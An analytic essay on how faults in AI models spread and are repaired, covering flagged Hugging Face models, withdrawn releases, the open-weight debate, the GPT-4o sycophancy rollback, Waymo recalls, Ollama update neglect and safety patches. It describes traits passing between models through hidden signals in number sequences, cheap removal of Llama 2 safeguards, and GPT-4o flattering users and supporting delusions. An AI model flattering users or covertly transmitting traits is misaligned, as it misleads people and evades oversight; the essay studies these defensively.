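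Nguyen and colleagues then examined how programmers used the flagged models. In 1,156 files from 817 projects, they replaced each model's name with a marker and used software to trace what the program did with it. None of the recurring patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether anyone had tampered with it. They also found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that made its flaw relevant, and 553 lacked adequate protection. In 261 cases the programmer had switched off an available safeguard or not switched it on.

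These figures measure exposure, and the study found no proof that anyone had been attacked. A model's name can appear in code that nobody runs, and an automatic scanner can be wrong. It is also less clear than the 24 derivatives suggest that models inherited the flaws, since only 57 of the 3,765 flagged models with a declared parent had a parent that the scanner also flagged.

Malicious code in a model file may attack the computer that opens it, but it does not normally end up in fine-tuned versions of the model. One likely reason is that fine-tuning software usually reads the weights from the old file and writes them to a new one. A learned fault is in the weights themselves, so the new file contains it unless the additional training removes it.

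Flaws in files are also much easier to correct than flaws in what a model has learned. A scanner can find dangerous code whatever the model is for, whereas finding the pneumonias a model misses requires X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. Converting a file to SafeTensors takes minutes and does not change the model's behaviour, so any learned faults remain. Yet the owners of 20 of the 24 derivatives had not converted them. Some of these owners had probably abandoned their models, and one family of models cannot represent all of Hugging Face. Still, people who have not converted a file seem unlikely to collect new data and retrain the model.

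### Attempts to withdraw a model

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and removed it within about a day. The team explained that it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic outputs. Other people had already downloaded the models, and they put copies back on Hugging Face, as the licence allowed. The models may not have been faulty, but Microsoft could no longer keep people from using them while it checked.

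Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been available for nearly two years when the company Runway deleted the model's download page in August 2024. Eight months earlier, Stanford researchers had reported finding images of child sexual abuse in the collection that supplied the model's training images. Runway gave no public reason for the deletion. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until someone changed the address, but other accounts soon offered the same model. Longpre and colleagues ranked models uploaded in the following year, and two such copies came second and fifth, with 2.4% and 1.1% of downloads.

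In the autumn of 2025, the US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented a sexual assault allegation against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, and said that it had never intended the model for factual questions from consumers. Google did not try to withdraw the weights, and developers could still download the model or use it through Google's programming interface. The removal made it harder for the public to ask Gemma factual questions on Google's own site, but copies that others had already downloaded could still invent the same allegation.

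These models were popular, so people had reason to keep them available. When someone deletes a model that few people have downloaded, it may well disappear.

### Faults that pass through training data

A fault can also spread without anyone copying the weights. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes how a misaligned model could corrupt another through number sequences, and also reports a harmless version of the experiment. The researchers instructed a GPT-4.1 nano model to love owls and had it write number sequences, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on only those sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the new model chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

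A short calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose a teacher and a student both start from the weights w₀, and some earlier training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The student learns to imitate the teacher's output for some input. Let J be the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes. To a first approximation, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by JΔ. One training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

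Δ_student ≈ η · JᵀJΔ

where η is again the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · Δ_student ≈ η · ‖JΔ‖²

A square cannot be negative, so imitation moves the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, sideways. This is true for any input, whether about owls, medicine or numbers.

The calculation depends on both models starting from the same weights, because the same change to the weights can have different effects in two unrelated models. The experiments fit this. The preference for owls did not pass from the GPT model to an unrelated Qwen model, and it did not appear when the researchers put the number sequences in the student's prompt instead of training it on them. The calculation applies only to small steps, and it does not predict which of the teacher's habits the student will pick up.

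Popular open-weight models make it easy for two developers to share a starting point. One company might fine-tune gpt-oss-120b and sell the resulting model's answers as training data to another company whose model also started from gpt-oss-120b. A record of which models were built from which would list both as derived from OpenAI's model but show no link between them, and deleting the first would not change the second. It is unknown how often traits spread this way outside the laboratory. Mixing in data from other sources would probably weaken the effect.

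Openly bad examples can pass errors between models that were not built from the same starting model. For example, a model trained on another model's wrong medical answers can learn those wrong answers too.

### The dispute over irreversible release

Hardly anyone disputes that a release is permanent, but people disagree about how much that matters. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, an agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, concluded that nobody could feasibly reverse a release. But it also found that it was unclear how much danger open weights added beyond that of closed models and search engines.

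*You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) argues that better safety methods will not apply to models already in circulation. Some abilities, especially those related to biological weapons, will be just as deadly in 2035 as they are now. Tests at the time of release may also underestimate what a model can do, and the developer cannot reverse the release if they do. A comment on *we have no plan for preventing loss of control in open* gives the example of the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released in July 2024. Later training methods could have turned it into a capable reasoning model, which was not possible at the time of release.

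Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Removing safeguards can also be cheap. NTIA cites researchers who did so with a Llama 2 model for less than $200.

Supporters of open release reply that permanence also has benefits. Outsiders can test a model's weights without the developer's permission, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can also fix problems that the original developer might overlook. In NTIA's example, someone building a therapy chatbot can add filters for harmful mental health advice.

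Users also gain independence from any one company. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. No company can switch that model off or change it overnight. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* describes a cyberattack that users of a closed model launched by accident. Safeguards kept other closed models from helping the defenders, who turned to an open-weight model instead.

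Commercial interests affect both sides of the debate over open models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models, none of them strong enough to develop its own chips. Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest.

Another argument for release is that one more open model adds little risk when similar ones already exist. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tested a version of this argument before releasing gpt-oss. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and it still did worse than o3, a closed model the company already offered. This is better evidence than testing the model as released, since others can fine-tune it too. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and it could use only the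 training methods of August 2025. The argument also doesn't apply to the first open model to reach a new level of danger, because no equivalent exists.

For that case, supporters often rely on the gap between closed and open models. In April 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* called a delay of 6 to 18 months a good balance because it gives society time to see what the best closed models can do before open ones catch up. The gap may be shorter. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts it at about six months, and Mozilla's September 2026 report at about four. In June, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) said it was already too late to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. He thought the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies had reached the same conclusion.

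In October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, reconsidered his recent claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April, when Anthropic announced the model and warned about its hacking abilities. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign of serious harm. That was before "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP.

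In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the claim but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive and turbulent period he now expected. He also discussed an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from visitors using the Firefox browser. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, and Lambert thinks such steps explain why a dangerous ability does not immediately cause widespread harm.

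Black October does not show that he was wrong. The Next Web reported that the researchers who found the PHP flaws had used models from OpenAI and Google, and most of the news that month was about flaws that people were fixing. But a month or two without a disaster is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is harmless, since nobody can withdraw it and attackers will keep finding new uses for it.

The danger of releasing a model that cannot be recalled depends largely on whether people can fix what it might attack. Once Firefox's developers repair a flaw and users install the update, no copy of GLM-5.3 can use that flaw against them. Nobody can update the human body against a new pathogen in the same way, although vaccines help. The case against irreversible release is therefore stronger for models that could help make biological weapons than for models that could help with hacking.

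This dispute mostly ignores ordinary faults, which are different because users may want them fixed. The clinic would gladly replace a model that misses pneumonias if someone told it about the fault and supplied a version that worked with its X-ray machine. A criminal with a dangerous model, by contrast, will refuse any repair that makes it safer, so the release of that copy is final.

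## How a repair reaches the systems in use

Suppose the developer of the clinic's model learns about the missed pneumonias and trains a version that catches them. If the developer hosted the model, it could move every customer to the new version in about a day. The maker of a connected fleet might need two weeks. But the clinic downloaded its copy, and the contractor who used to handle updates has left, so someone else there would have to hear about the new version, decide to trust it and install it.

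### Hosted models and the GPT-4o rollback

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within five days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had become too flattering and supported delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to an update that combined several changes, meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which several reward signals score the model's answers and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with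 them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 1.0. If the ratings count for 40% of the total, the honest answer gets 0.80 and the flattering one 0.76. Raising their weight to 50% changes the scores to 0.75 and 0.80, so training begins to favour flattery.

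OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The update did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but this trial could hardly have revealed the fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

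OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched the feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to do anything to get the older version back.

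OpenAI was fast partly because the fault was easy to see and came from an update, so the previous version did not have it. However, a rollback also removes whatever the update had improved, and OpenAI still had to find a way to use the feedback and newer data without causing the flattery.

### Connected fleets and Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, owns all its driverless cars and can change their software remotely. It can therefore carry out a recall for a software fault without bringing cars to a workshop or asking other owners to agree. This makes its recent recalls a good test of how much it helps when repairs are easy to deliver.

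| Fault | First known event | Limits on use | Repair on every car | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | None in Waymo's filing | 17 November 2025 | More incidents |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | After the April events and again in May | 29 June 2026 | More incidents in October and November |
| Slowing but not stopping for flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | The same day | None when Waymo filed its report in May | |
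| Driving in closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | 11 November 2026 | None by 30 November | Freeway rides remain suspended |

The school-bus fault came from a software update, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them out of the way of buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Together, the feature and the change could cause a car that had stopped for a school bus to wrongly register that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

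Waymo's own monitoring caught the first such event. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the repair reached all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Delivery took 12 of the 56 days between the first known event and the last update. Noticing the pattern, diagnosing it and preparing a repair took most of the rest.

The incidents continued. In a letter cited by The Robot Report, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents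 took place after Waymo said every car had the update. The later incidents may have a different cause, which NHTSA intends to determine. But a company can't tell that its cars will stop for school buses just by confirming that they all have the new software.

Waymo had similar trouble with construction zones. On 18 May 2026, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where people were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the cars failed to recognise the zone, or their software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. In June it sent 3,871 cars an update that improved recognition, changed the priorities, and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

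On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The company stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second such halt of the year. Before the state lifts the restriction, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

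Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One concerned how its cars respond to an officer's hand signals at intersections, and Waymo had already finished the update for it on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other, for closed freeway lanes, had no repair. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of cars at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, and reports that Waymo was still working on a repair at the end of the month.

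Waymo was able to limit what its cars did remotely before it could fix their software. After an empty car drove into a flooded road on 20 April, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules that day so that its cars would avoid places where fast roads were likely to flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars, all of which received these limits immediately. Because the software still had the fault, NHTSA marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report. For passengers, the limits were probably the more important measure. They made the cars less useful, but Waymo could apply them without first working out how to make a car recognise deep water.

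Waymo will also need time to find out whether its next freeway repair works. Rivers gives eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, or about 0.22 a day. If nothing had changed, the chance of t days without an incident would be

e^(−0.22t)

If incidents were still as frequent as before, the chance of seeing none would fall to 5% after about 14 days. Two weeks of normal freeway service without an incident would therefore be fair evidence that they had become less frequent. Showing that they had become ten times rarer would take about 140 days without one. This calculation treats incidents as independent, but three cars entered the same closure on 5 November, so in practice Waymo would need longer. Waymo is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it will also collect evidence more slowly if it uses fewer cars for this than it did for its taxi service.

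Waymo's two-week deliveries are close to the best that a connected fleet can achieve. Makers of privately owned cars have a harder job, because an update may have to wait until the car connects and the owner agrees. If the repair involves a new part, the owner has to read a letter, book an appointment and do without the car for a day. The letter may not reach owners who have moved, or who bought the car second-hand and never told the manufacturer.

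### Why updates wait on users' own machines

People who run a model themselves may not know that a repair exists. Many use Ollama, a free program for downloading open-weight models and running them on one's own computer. Its developers repaired a serious security flaw in a version released on 25 February 2026, but the technology site Borecraft reports that the release notes did not flag it as a security update, so many people never realised they should install it. An outside organisation assigned the flaw a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams look for, only on 28 April. Until then, even a careful administrator had little reason to hurry. Faults that a model learns in training seldom get a CVE number, and people who download a model from a public website often leave no address to which warnings could be sent.

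Other users know about updates and avoid them. A programmer who builds a product on a model often specifies an exact version so that the product keeps behaving the same way. The product will use a repaired version only after the programmer changes the version number, which nobody may remember to do once the product is finished.

Retesting is another reason for delay, though not always a good one. Comparing the two versions on stored X-rays would take about an hour of a radiologist's time. If the old version misses one extra pneumonia every two months, waiting a week for the comparison adds about 0.1 missed cases on average. That is a reasonable risk to take to find out whether the new version makes other errors, but waiting a year because nobody has arranged the comparison adds six missed cases.

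The repaired version may need more memory than the user's computer has. Developers tend to focus on their newest models, which can be larger than the old ones. At two bytes per weight, a model with 4 billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes of memory, and one with 27 billion takes up about 54. If a clinic's graphics card has 16 gigabytes and only the larger model is repaired, the clinic has to buy a new machine, compress the larger model and test it again, or keep using the faulty smaller one.

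All this requires somebody to be responsible for the software, and nobody at the clinic is. The doctors did not choose the model's version, don't know where the contractor found it, and have no password for the page where warnings might appear. Sending more notices would help only if one reached a person who knew what to do.

### How many copies remain unrepaired

A simple formula separates users who update slowly from those who never update:

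u(t) = f + (1 − f) · 2^(−t/h)

Here u(t) is the share of copies still unrepaired t days after the repair comes out, and f is the share that will never get it. The remaining copies, a share of 1 − f, are repaired with a half-life of h days, so half of these copies that are still unrepaired receive the repair every h days.

Suppose f is 20% and h is 30 days. These figures are illustrative. After 90 days, three half-lives have passed, so an eighth of the slow updaters are still waiting, and

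u(90) = 0.2 + 0.8 · 1/8 = 0.30

After a year, nearly all the slow updaters have finished, and the remaining 20% consists almost entirely of copies that will never change.

The table applies this to a hundred clinics with the new X-ray machine. Without a repair, each clinic would miss six more pneumonias a year, for a total of 600.

| Assumptions | Unrepaired after 90 days | Unrepaired after a year | Additional missed pneumonias in that year |
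|---|---|---|---|
| f = 20%, h = 30 days | 30% | 20% | 177 |
| f = 20%, h = 15 days | 21% | 20% | 148 |
| f = 10%, h = 30 days | 21% | 10% | 124 |

After 90 days, making people update twice as fast has prevented about as many missed cases as halving the number who never update. By the end of the year, halving that number has prevented nearly twice as many, and the difference keeps growing. In the first row, 120 of the 177 missed pneumonias occur at the twenty clinics that never install the repair. Automatic reminders mostly speed up people who would have updated anyway. Sending a technician would help those twenty clinics more, but only if someone knows where they are.

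The formula simplifies what happens in practice. People often update in a rush after a frightening news story, not at a steady rate. Old computers also break, and their replacements usually come with newer software, so f eventually changes. An X-ray machine's computer, though, might not be replaced for ten years.

### What exposed servers reveal about updating

The best evidence on neglected copies comes from servers left open to the internet, because researchers can find them and often read their version numbers. This evidence is mostly about Ollama, a program that runs models, rather than about faults in the models themselves.

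LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 exposed Ollama servers in February. About 1,000 of them, or 8%, were running versions with a flaw that was publicly catalogued in 2024. An attacker with a widely available hacking tool can use the flaw to take full control of the computer within seconds. A repair and proof of the danger were already available to the owners of these servers.

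The 8% probably underestimates how many people fail to update, so it is weak evidence that f is smaller than in the example above. Many of the servers are new, and someone who installs Ollama today gets a version without the flaw. If half of the 12,269 had appeared since the repair, the share of older servers still unrepaired would be about 16%. Growth on that scale is plausible. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, in the newsletter insecurestack, compares a search from September 2025 that found 1,139 exposed servers with the same search in April 2026, which found more than 25,000. Better scanning explains part of the increase but, according to the newsletter, probably not all of it.

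Malware Patrol's *Over 14000 Ollama instances exposed to the internet* gives a worse impression. In a sample of 4,400 servers, only about 7% ran the latest stable release, and nearly 38% ran one of four older versions from a single series. But a server that is one release behind isn't necessarily at risk, and if the latest release had come out a few days before the scan, even a careful owner might not have installed it. The share of servers with a particular known flaw is a more useful measure than the share running the newest version.

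Nobody knows how many servers there are in total. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 10,600 in September 2025, the same month as the search that found 1,139. Only 1,500 of the 10,600 answered a test question. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports 175,000 from a joint study by Censys and the security company SentinelOne, while Borecraft cites an estimate of 300,000. The methods differ too much for these figures to show a trend. A developer who wanted to warn every owner of an exposed server could not compile a reliable list, and the clinic's computer would not be on it if the computer is behind a firewall.

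The owners of exposed servers are also not typical. They may be worse than others at updating, since they made the mistake of leaving a server open, but many must have some technical skill to have set one up at all. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* places 32% of the exposed machines with large cloud companies and 32% on telecom and home networks. These figures don't identify who maintains the machines, since one in a large data centre may belong to a student who rented it and forgot about it.

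Neglecting a system is more dangerous when its model can take actions. SC Media reports that 48% of the exposed servers supported tool calling, which lets a model run code, use other programs or look up live data. Agents that people install on their own computers, such as OpenClaw, carry a similar risk because a flaw in one may give an attacker access to any files and accounts its owner has connected.

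Updating Ollama would not correct a fault the model has learned, because the program and the models it runs are separate files, and a new version of the program can run the same old weights. An owner could install every security update and have the latest version of Ollama, but still be using a model that misses pneumonias.

### What central control costs

An operator who can update every copy at once can spread a fault as quickly as a repair. OpenAI sent its faulty update to all of ChatGPT's users within about two days, before anyone there had recognised the problem. Waymo's August 2025 release put the school-bus fault into more than 3,000 cars. When people manage their own machines, slow updating offers some accidental protection, because those who wait can hear about a bad version from those who have already installed it.

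Operators can get some of the same protection by releasing an update in stages. If OpenAI had sent its update to 1% of users for a week, about 5 million people would have received it instead of 500 million. OpenAI did run a small trial, but the fault went undetected because the trial measured whether people liked the answers. A staged release helps only if somebody checks for the right problems during each stage. It also delays good repairs, so an operator might reasonably send an urgent repair to everybody at once and test a change of personality more slowly.

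Central updates can also invalidate users' own tests. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in about a year. If the clinic's X-ray model changed as often, it would go through about six versions in the 14 months needed to collect enough cases for one test, and the clinic would be measuring a mixture of them. OpenAI did not announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. An announcement would tell the clinic when to restart its test, but collecting enough cases would still take 14 months.

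Providers can avoid this by letting customers stay on a fixed version, but only until they retire that version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. Some had grown attached to the older model's warmth, which other users found excessive. Businesses have more practical reasons to object, since they may have spent months adapting their instructions to a model and checking the results.

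Remote access can also help attackers, because anyone who can impersonate the sender of an update may be able to install software on every machine that accepts it. Ollama's Windows version updates itself, which should help people who forget to do it. Borecraft describes two flaws in the updater that security researchers published in April 2026. The program was supposed to verify each update's digital signature, which proves who made it, but the check did nothing. An attacker could use the two flaws together to install a program that ran silently every time the user logged in. Borecraft found no published repair in the versions released over the following weeks, and a repair would normally have been delivered through the same updater.

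## Repairs and safeguards for copies that no one controls

Owners of modified models, such as the company behind the homework app, could repair them much more easily if the developer published only the correction, in a small file that they could add to any model made from the original. Researchers have built such patches. Others have tried to protect models before release, so that less needs repairing afterwards, or to trace copies so that someone can warn their owners.

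### One patch for many derivatives

Let θ stand for all the weights of a model. An owner who applies such a patch computes

θ(deployed) = θ(fine-tuned) + φ

where φ is the correction, which the developer works out once from the original model. The owner's own training stays in place, because the patch adds to the weights instead of replacing them.

The correction φ may not work as well on a derivative as on the original. To a first approximation, it changes the output for an input x by J(x, θ) · φ, where J(x, θ) is how much each output changes when each weight in θ changes. Since J depends on the weights, φ can have a different effect on a derivative, especially if fine-tuning changed its weights a lot.

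*Safety Direction Adapter*, published in November 2026, tests such a patch on models that other people had modified and put on Hugging Face. The researchers chose two small original models and 12 public models related to them. The originals were a Llama 3.2 model with about one billion weights and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion. For all 14 models, the researchers used a total of 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks, about 60% to build patches and the rest for scoring.

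To make the patch, they gave the original model harmful and harmless prompts and recorded its internal signals at the end of each one. In every layer, they subtracted the average signal for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v. For a weight matrix W of the original model, the patch is

ΔW = λ · v(vᵀW)

where λ sets the strength, 0.2 for these small models. Adding ΔW to the derivative's own matrix adds 20% of whatever the original would have produced along v. Suppose v = (1, 0), and for some input the original layer produces (3, 4) but the fine-tuned one produces (1, 4). The patched layer produces (1.6, 4), which brings back part of what fine-tuning removed and leaves the other number alone. Computing the directions takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

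The table gives average scores out of 100, where higher is better. The first two columns measure how well the models resist harmful requests and requests for help with cyberattacks. The third measures how often they answer harmless requests instead of refusing them.

| | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama original | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
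| Llama derivatives | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Llama derivatives with patch | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen original | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen derivatives | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen derivatives with patch | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 46.1 |

The Llama derivatives had lost about 4.2 points overall, and the patch recovered 2.3 of them. Their score on harmful requests had fallen by 4.9 points, and the patch raised it by 8.5, which put it above the original model's score. But their largest loss was in general ability, and the patch restored none of it.

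The Qwen derivatives, by contrast, resisted harmful requests about as well as the original but refused far more harmless ones, and the patch made this over-refusal slightly worse. It recovered 2.8 of the 7.7 points they had lost overall, mainly by raising the cyberattack score well above the original's. The patch strengthens refusals even when weak refusals are not the problem, so an owner needs to diagnose the model's problem before applying it.

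The averages also hide the fact that three of the eight Llama derivatives got worse overall with the patch, by between 1.1 and 2.0 points. One of the eight is the raw model from before Llama's safety training, not really a derivative, and it accounts for much of the measured loss. The other seven had lost an average of 3.1 points on harmful requests, compared with 4.9 for all eight.

The results depend heavily on how the researchers build the patch. A cruder version, which used a single direction throughout the model, raised the Qwen derivatives' cyberattack score by 26.8 points but cut their score on harmless requests to 4.6. A deployer who checked only the cyberattack score would have missed this damage. In another experiment, on only two models, the researchers replaced the harmless prompts used to compute v with ordinary instructions. For one of the Llama models that the patch had harmed,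 an overall loss of 1.8 points became a gain of 0.5. A Qwen model also improved, though its gain on harmful requests shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

The patch did less for larger models. Llama derivatives with eight billion weights had lost 6.0 points, and the patch restored 0.6. Qwen derivatives with 27 billion weights became better at resisting harmful requests, but their score on harmless requests fell by 7.6 points and their overall average by 0.4. An older patching method, RESTA, matched the new patch's overall gain on the small Llama models and slightly improved their answers to harmless requests.

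All these figures are rough, because three AI models judged the answers and often disagreed. They were unanimous on only 22.4% of 275,966 items. Three judges choosing yes or no at random would agree 25% of the time, although some items allowed more than two verdicts. Some answers that began with an apology and a refusal still counted as harmful. Using one judge's verdicts instead of the majority's could turn a gain on harmful requests into a loss. The researchers therefore treat the size of the changes as uncertain. They also did not test prompts that an attacker had optimised against the patched model.

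An owner who wants the patch has to know which original their model came from, load the file, and test the model with and without it. The researchers accept skipping the tests only for low-stakes uses or as a stopgap. If the patch makes things worse, the owner can remove it. Someone could reverse the patch to weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers plan to review patches for misuse before releasing them. This review is sensible, but it may make the patches harder for honest owners to get.

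### Patches from a host or a vendor

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, designed a patch for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data and host the results. Such a company cannot know what data its customers will bring, so it prepares the patch using a copy of its model that it damages deliberately. It briefly trains the copy on a mixture of harmful answers and ordinary tasks, freezes it, and trains the patch to bring back refusals without making the copy worse at the tasks. Then it damages the copy a little more and trains the patch again. After many rounds, the patch can repair damage ranging from slight to severe. The company adds the same patch to every customer's model, which takes about half a second.

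The researchers tested the method on a Llama model with eight billion weights and a Qwen model with nine billion. After fine-tuning on purely harmful examples, the models answered 2% to 18% of harmful requests safely without the patch and all of them with it. On the hardest of the three harmful datasets, the best rival method reached 23% for Llama and 38% for Qwen. When the customer's data mixed harmful examples with a useful task, the patched models answered at least 94% of harmful requests safely, and their accuracy on the task stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the unpatched models'. One rival, SafeDelta, was about as safe on the mixed data, but in one case it cut accuracy in mathematics from 40% to 2%.

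These results look much better than those of *Safety Direction Adapter*, but the tests were easier because the harmful requests were plainly harmful and the useful tasks were summarising conversations, writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems. The researchers left borderline requests for later work, so it is unclear whether a patched medical assistant would still answer a nurse's question about a lethal dose.

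Customers don't have to install this patch, or even know about it. But the method assumes that the company keeps both the weights and the patch to itself, because a customer who had both could subtract the patch from the weights. The company also can't add the patch to copies that people have already downloaded.

Arif and colleagues designed their patches for vendors to send to customers. Each patch is a short learned prefix added to the start of every input. For a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, the prefix contains about 200,000 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 0.4 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the model, so even a clinic with a poor connection could download the patch in seconds. The prefix reduced toxicity by 69% and slowed the model by 2.5%. An adapter with about 200 times as many numbers reduced toxicity by 73% but slowed the model by 24%.

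The prefixes combine poorly when a model has several faults. Arif and colleagues made one patch against toxic text and another against gender bias. The toxicity patch alone cut the share of prompts that produced toxic text from 100% to 43%. Averaging the two patches returned it to 100%. Placing one after the other gave 83%, even though the researchers had trained the bias patch to work alongside the toxicity patch. The best compromise was a single patch trained on both problems in turn, which almost eliminated the measured bias but left toxic text at 58%. A vendor therefore cannot issue a separate patch for every fault and expect customers to combine them. It would have to retrain a joint patch for each new fault and get customers to replace the old one.

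All these patches are meant to restore a language model's refusals or reduce its toxic or biased text, and none of the researchers tested them on a diagnostic fault. In principle, the developer of the clinic's X-ray model could train a patch φ on images from the new machine. The developer would still need enough confirmed pneumonia cases, and the clinic would need stored images to test whether the patch worked with the contractor's changes.

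### Filtering the training data

A developer can search the training text for material on dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, and remove it before training begins. The model then cannot easily provide that information because it never learned it. Later fine-tuning can bring back much less than it can after unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Filtering the training text also protects every copy of the model, including those whose owners would refuse a patch.

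According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the *Deep Ignorance* project (2025) found that filtering a model's training data could be over ten times as effective as safeguards added after training when someone deliberately fine-tuned the model to be harmful. The institute, which carried out the project with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, reports no significant loss of performance. According to Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

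Casper and colleagues, however, cite OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective, and suggest that success may depend on the details of the method. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how much computing power they used to find it, so it is hard to tell why one attempt worked and another did not.

Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes most of a scientific field. It works less well for narrow scientific topics, or for general tendencies such as using toxic language and complying with harmful requests. It may also be a poor fit for computer security, because people learn to attack and defend software from much the same material. Removing that material could make the model less useful to people repairing software flaws.

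Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers supplied a relevant text. Many models can now search the web, so this may be a serious limitation. A model with knowledge of a field may search better than one without it, as experts usually search better than beginners, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

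Filtering has the advantage that ordinary users don't have to install anything, but the developer must decide what to remove before training. If a fault is found later, the developer would have to filter the data again and train a new model, and the owners of existing copies would have to replace them. Filtering could not have prevented the clinic's fault, which came from missing examples. The clinic's new machine had not yet produced any images when the developer trained the model.

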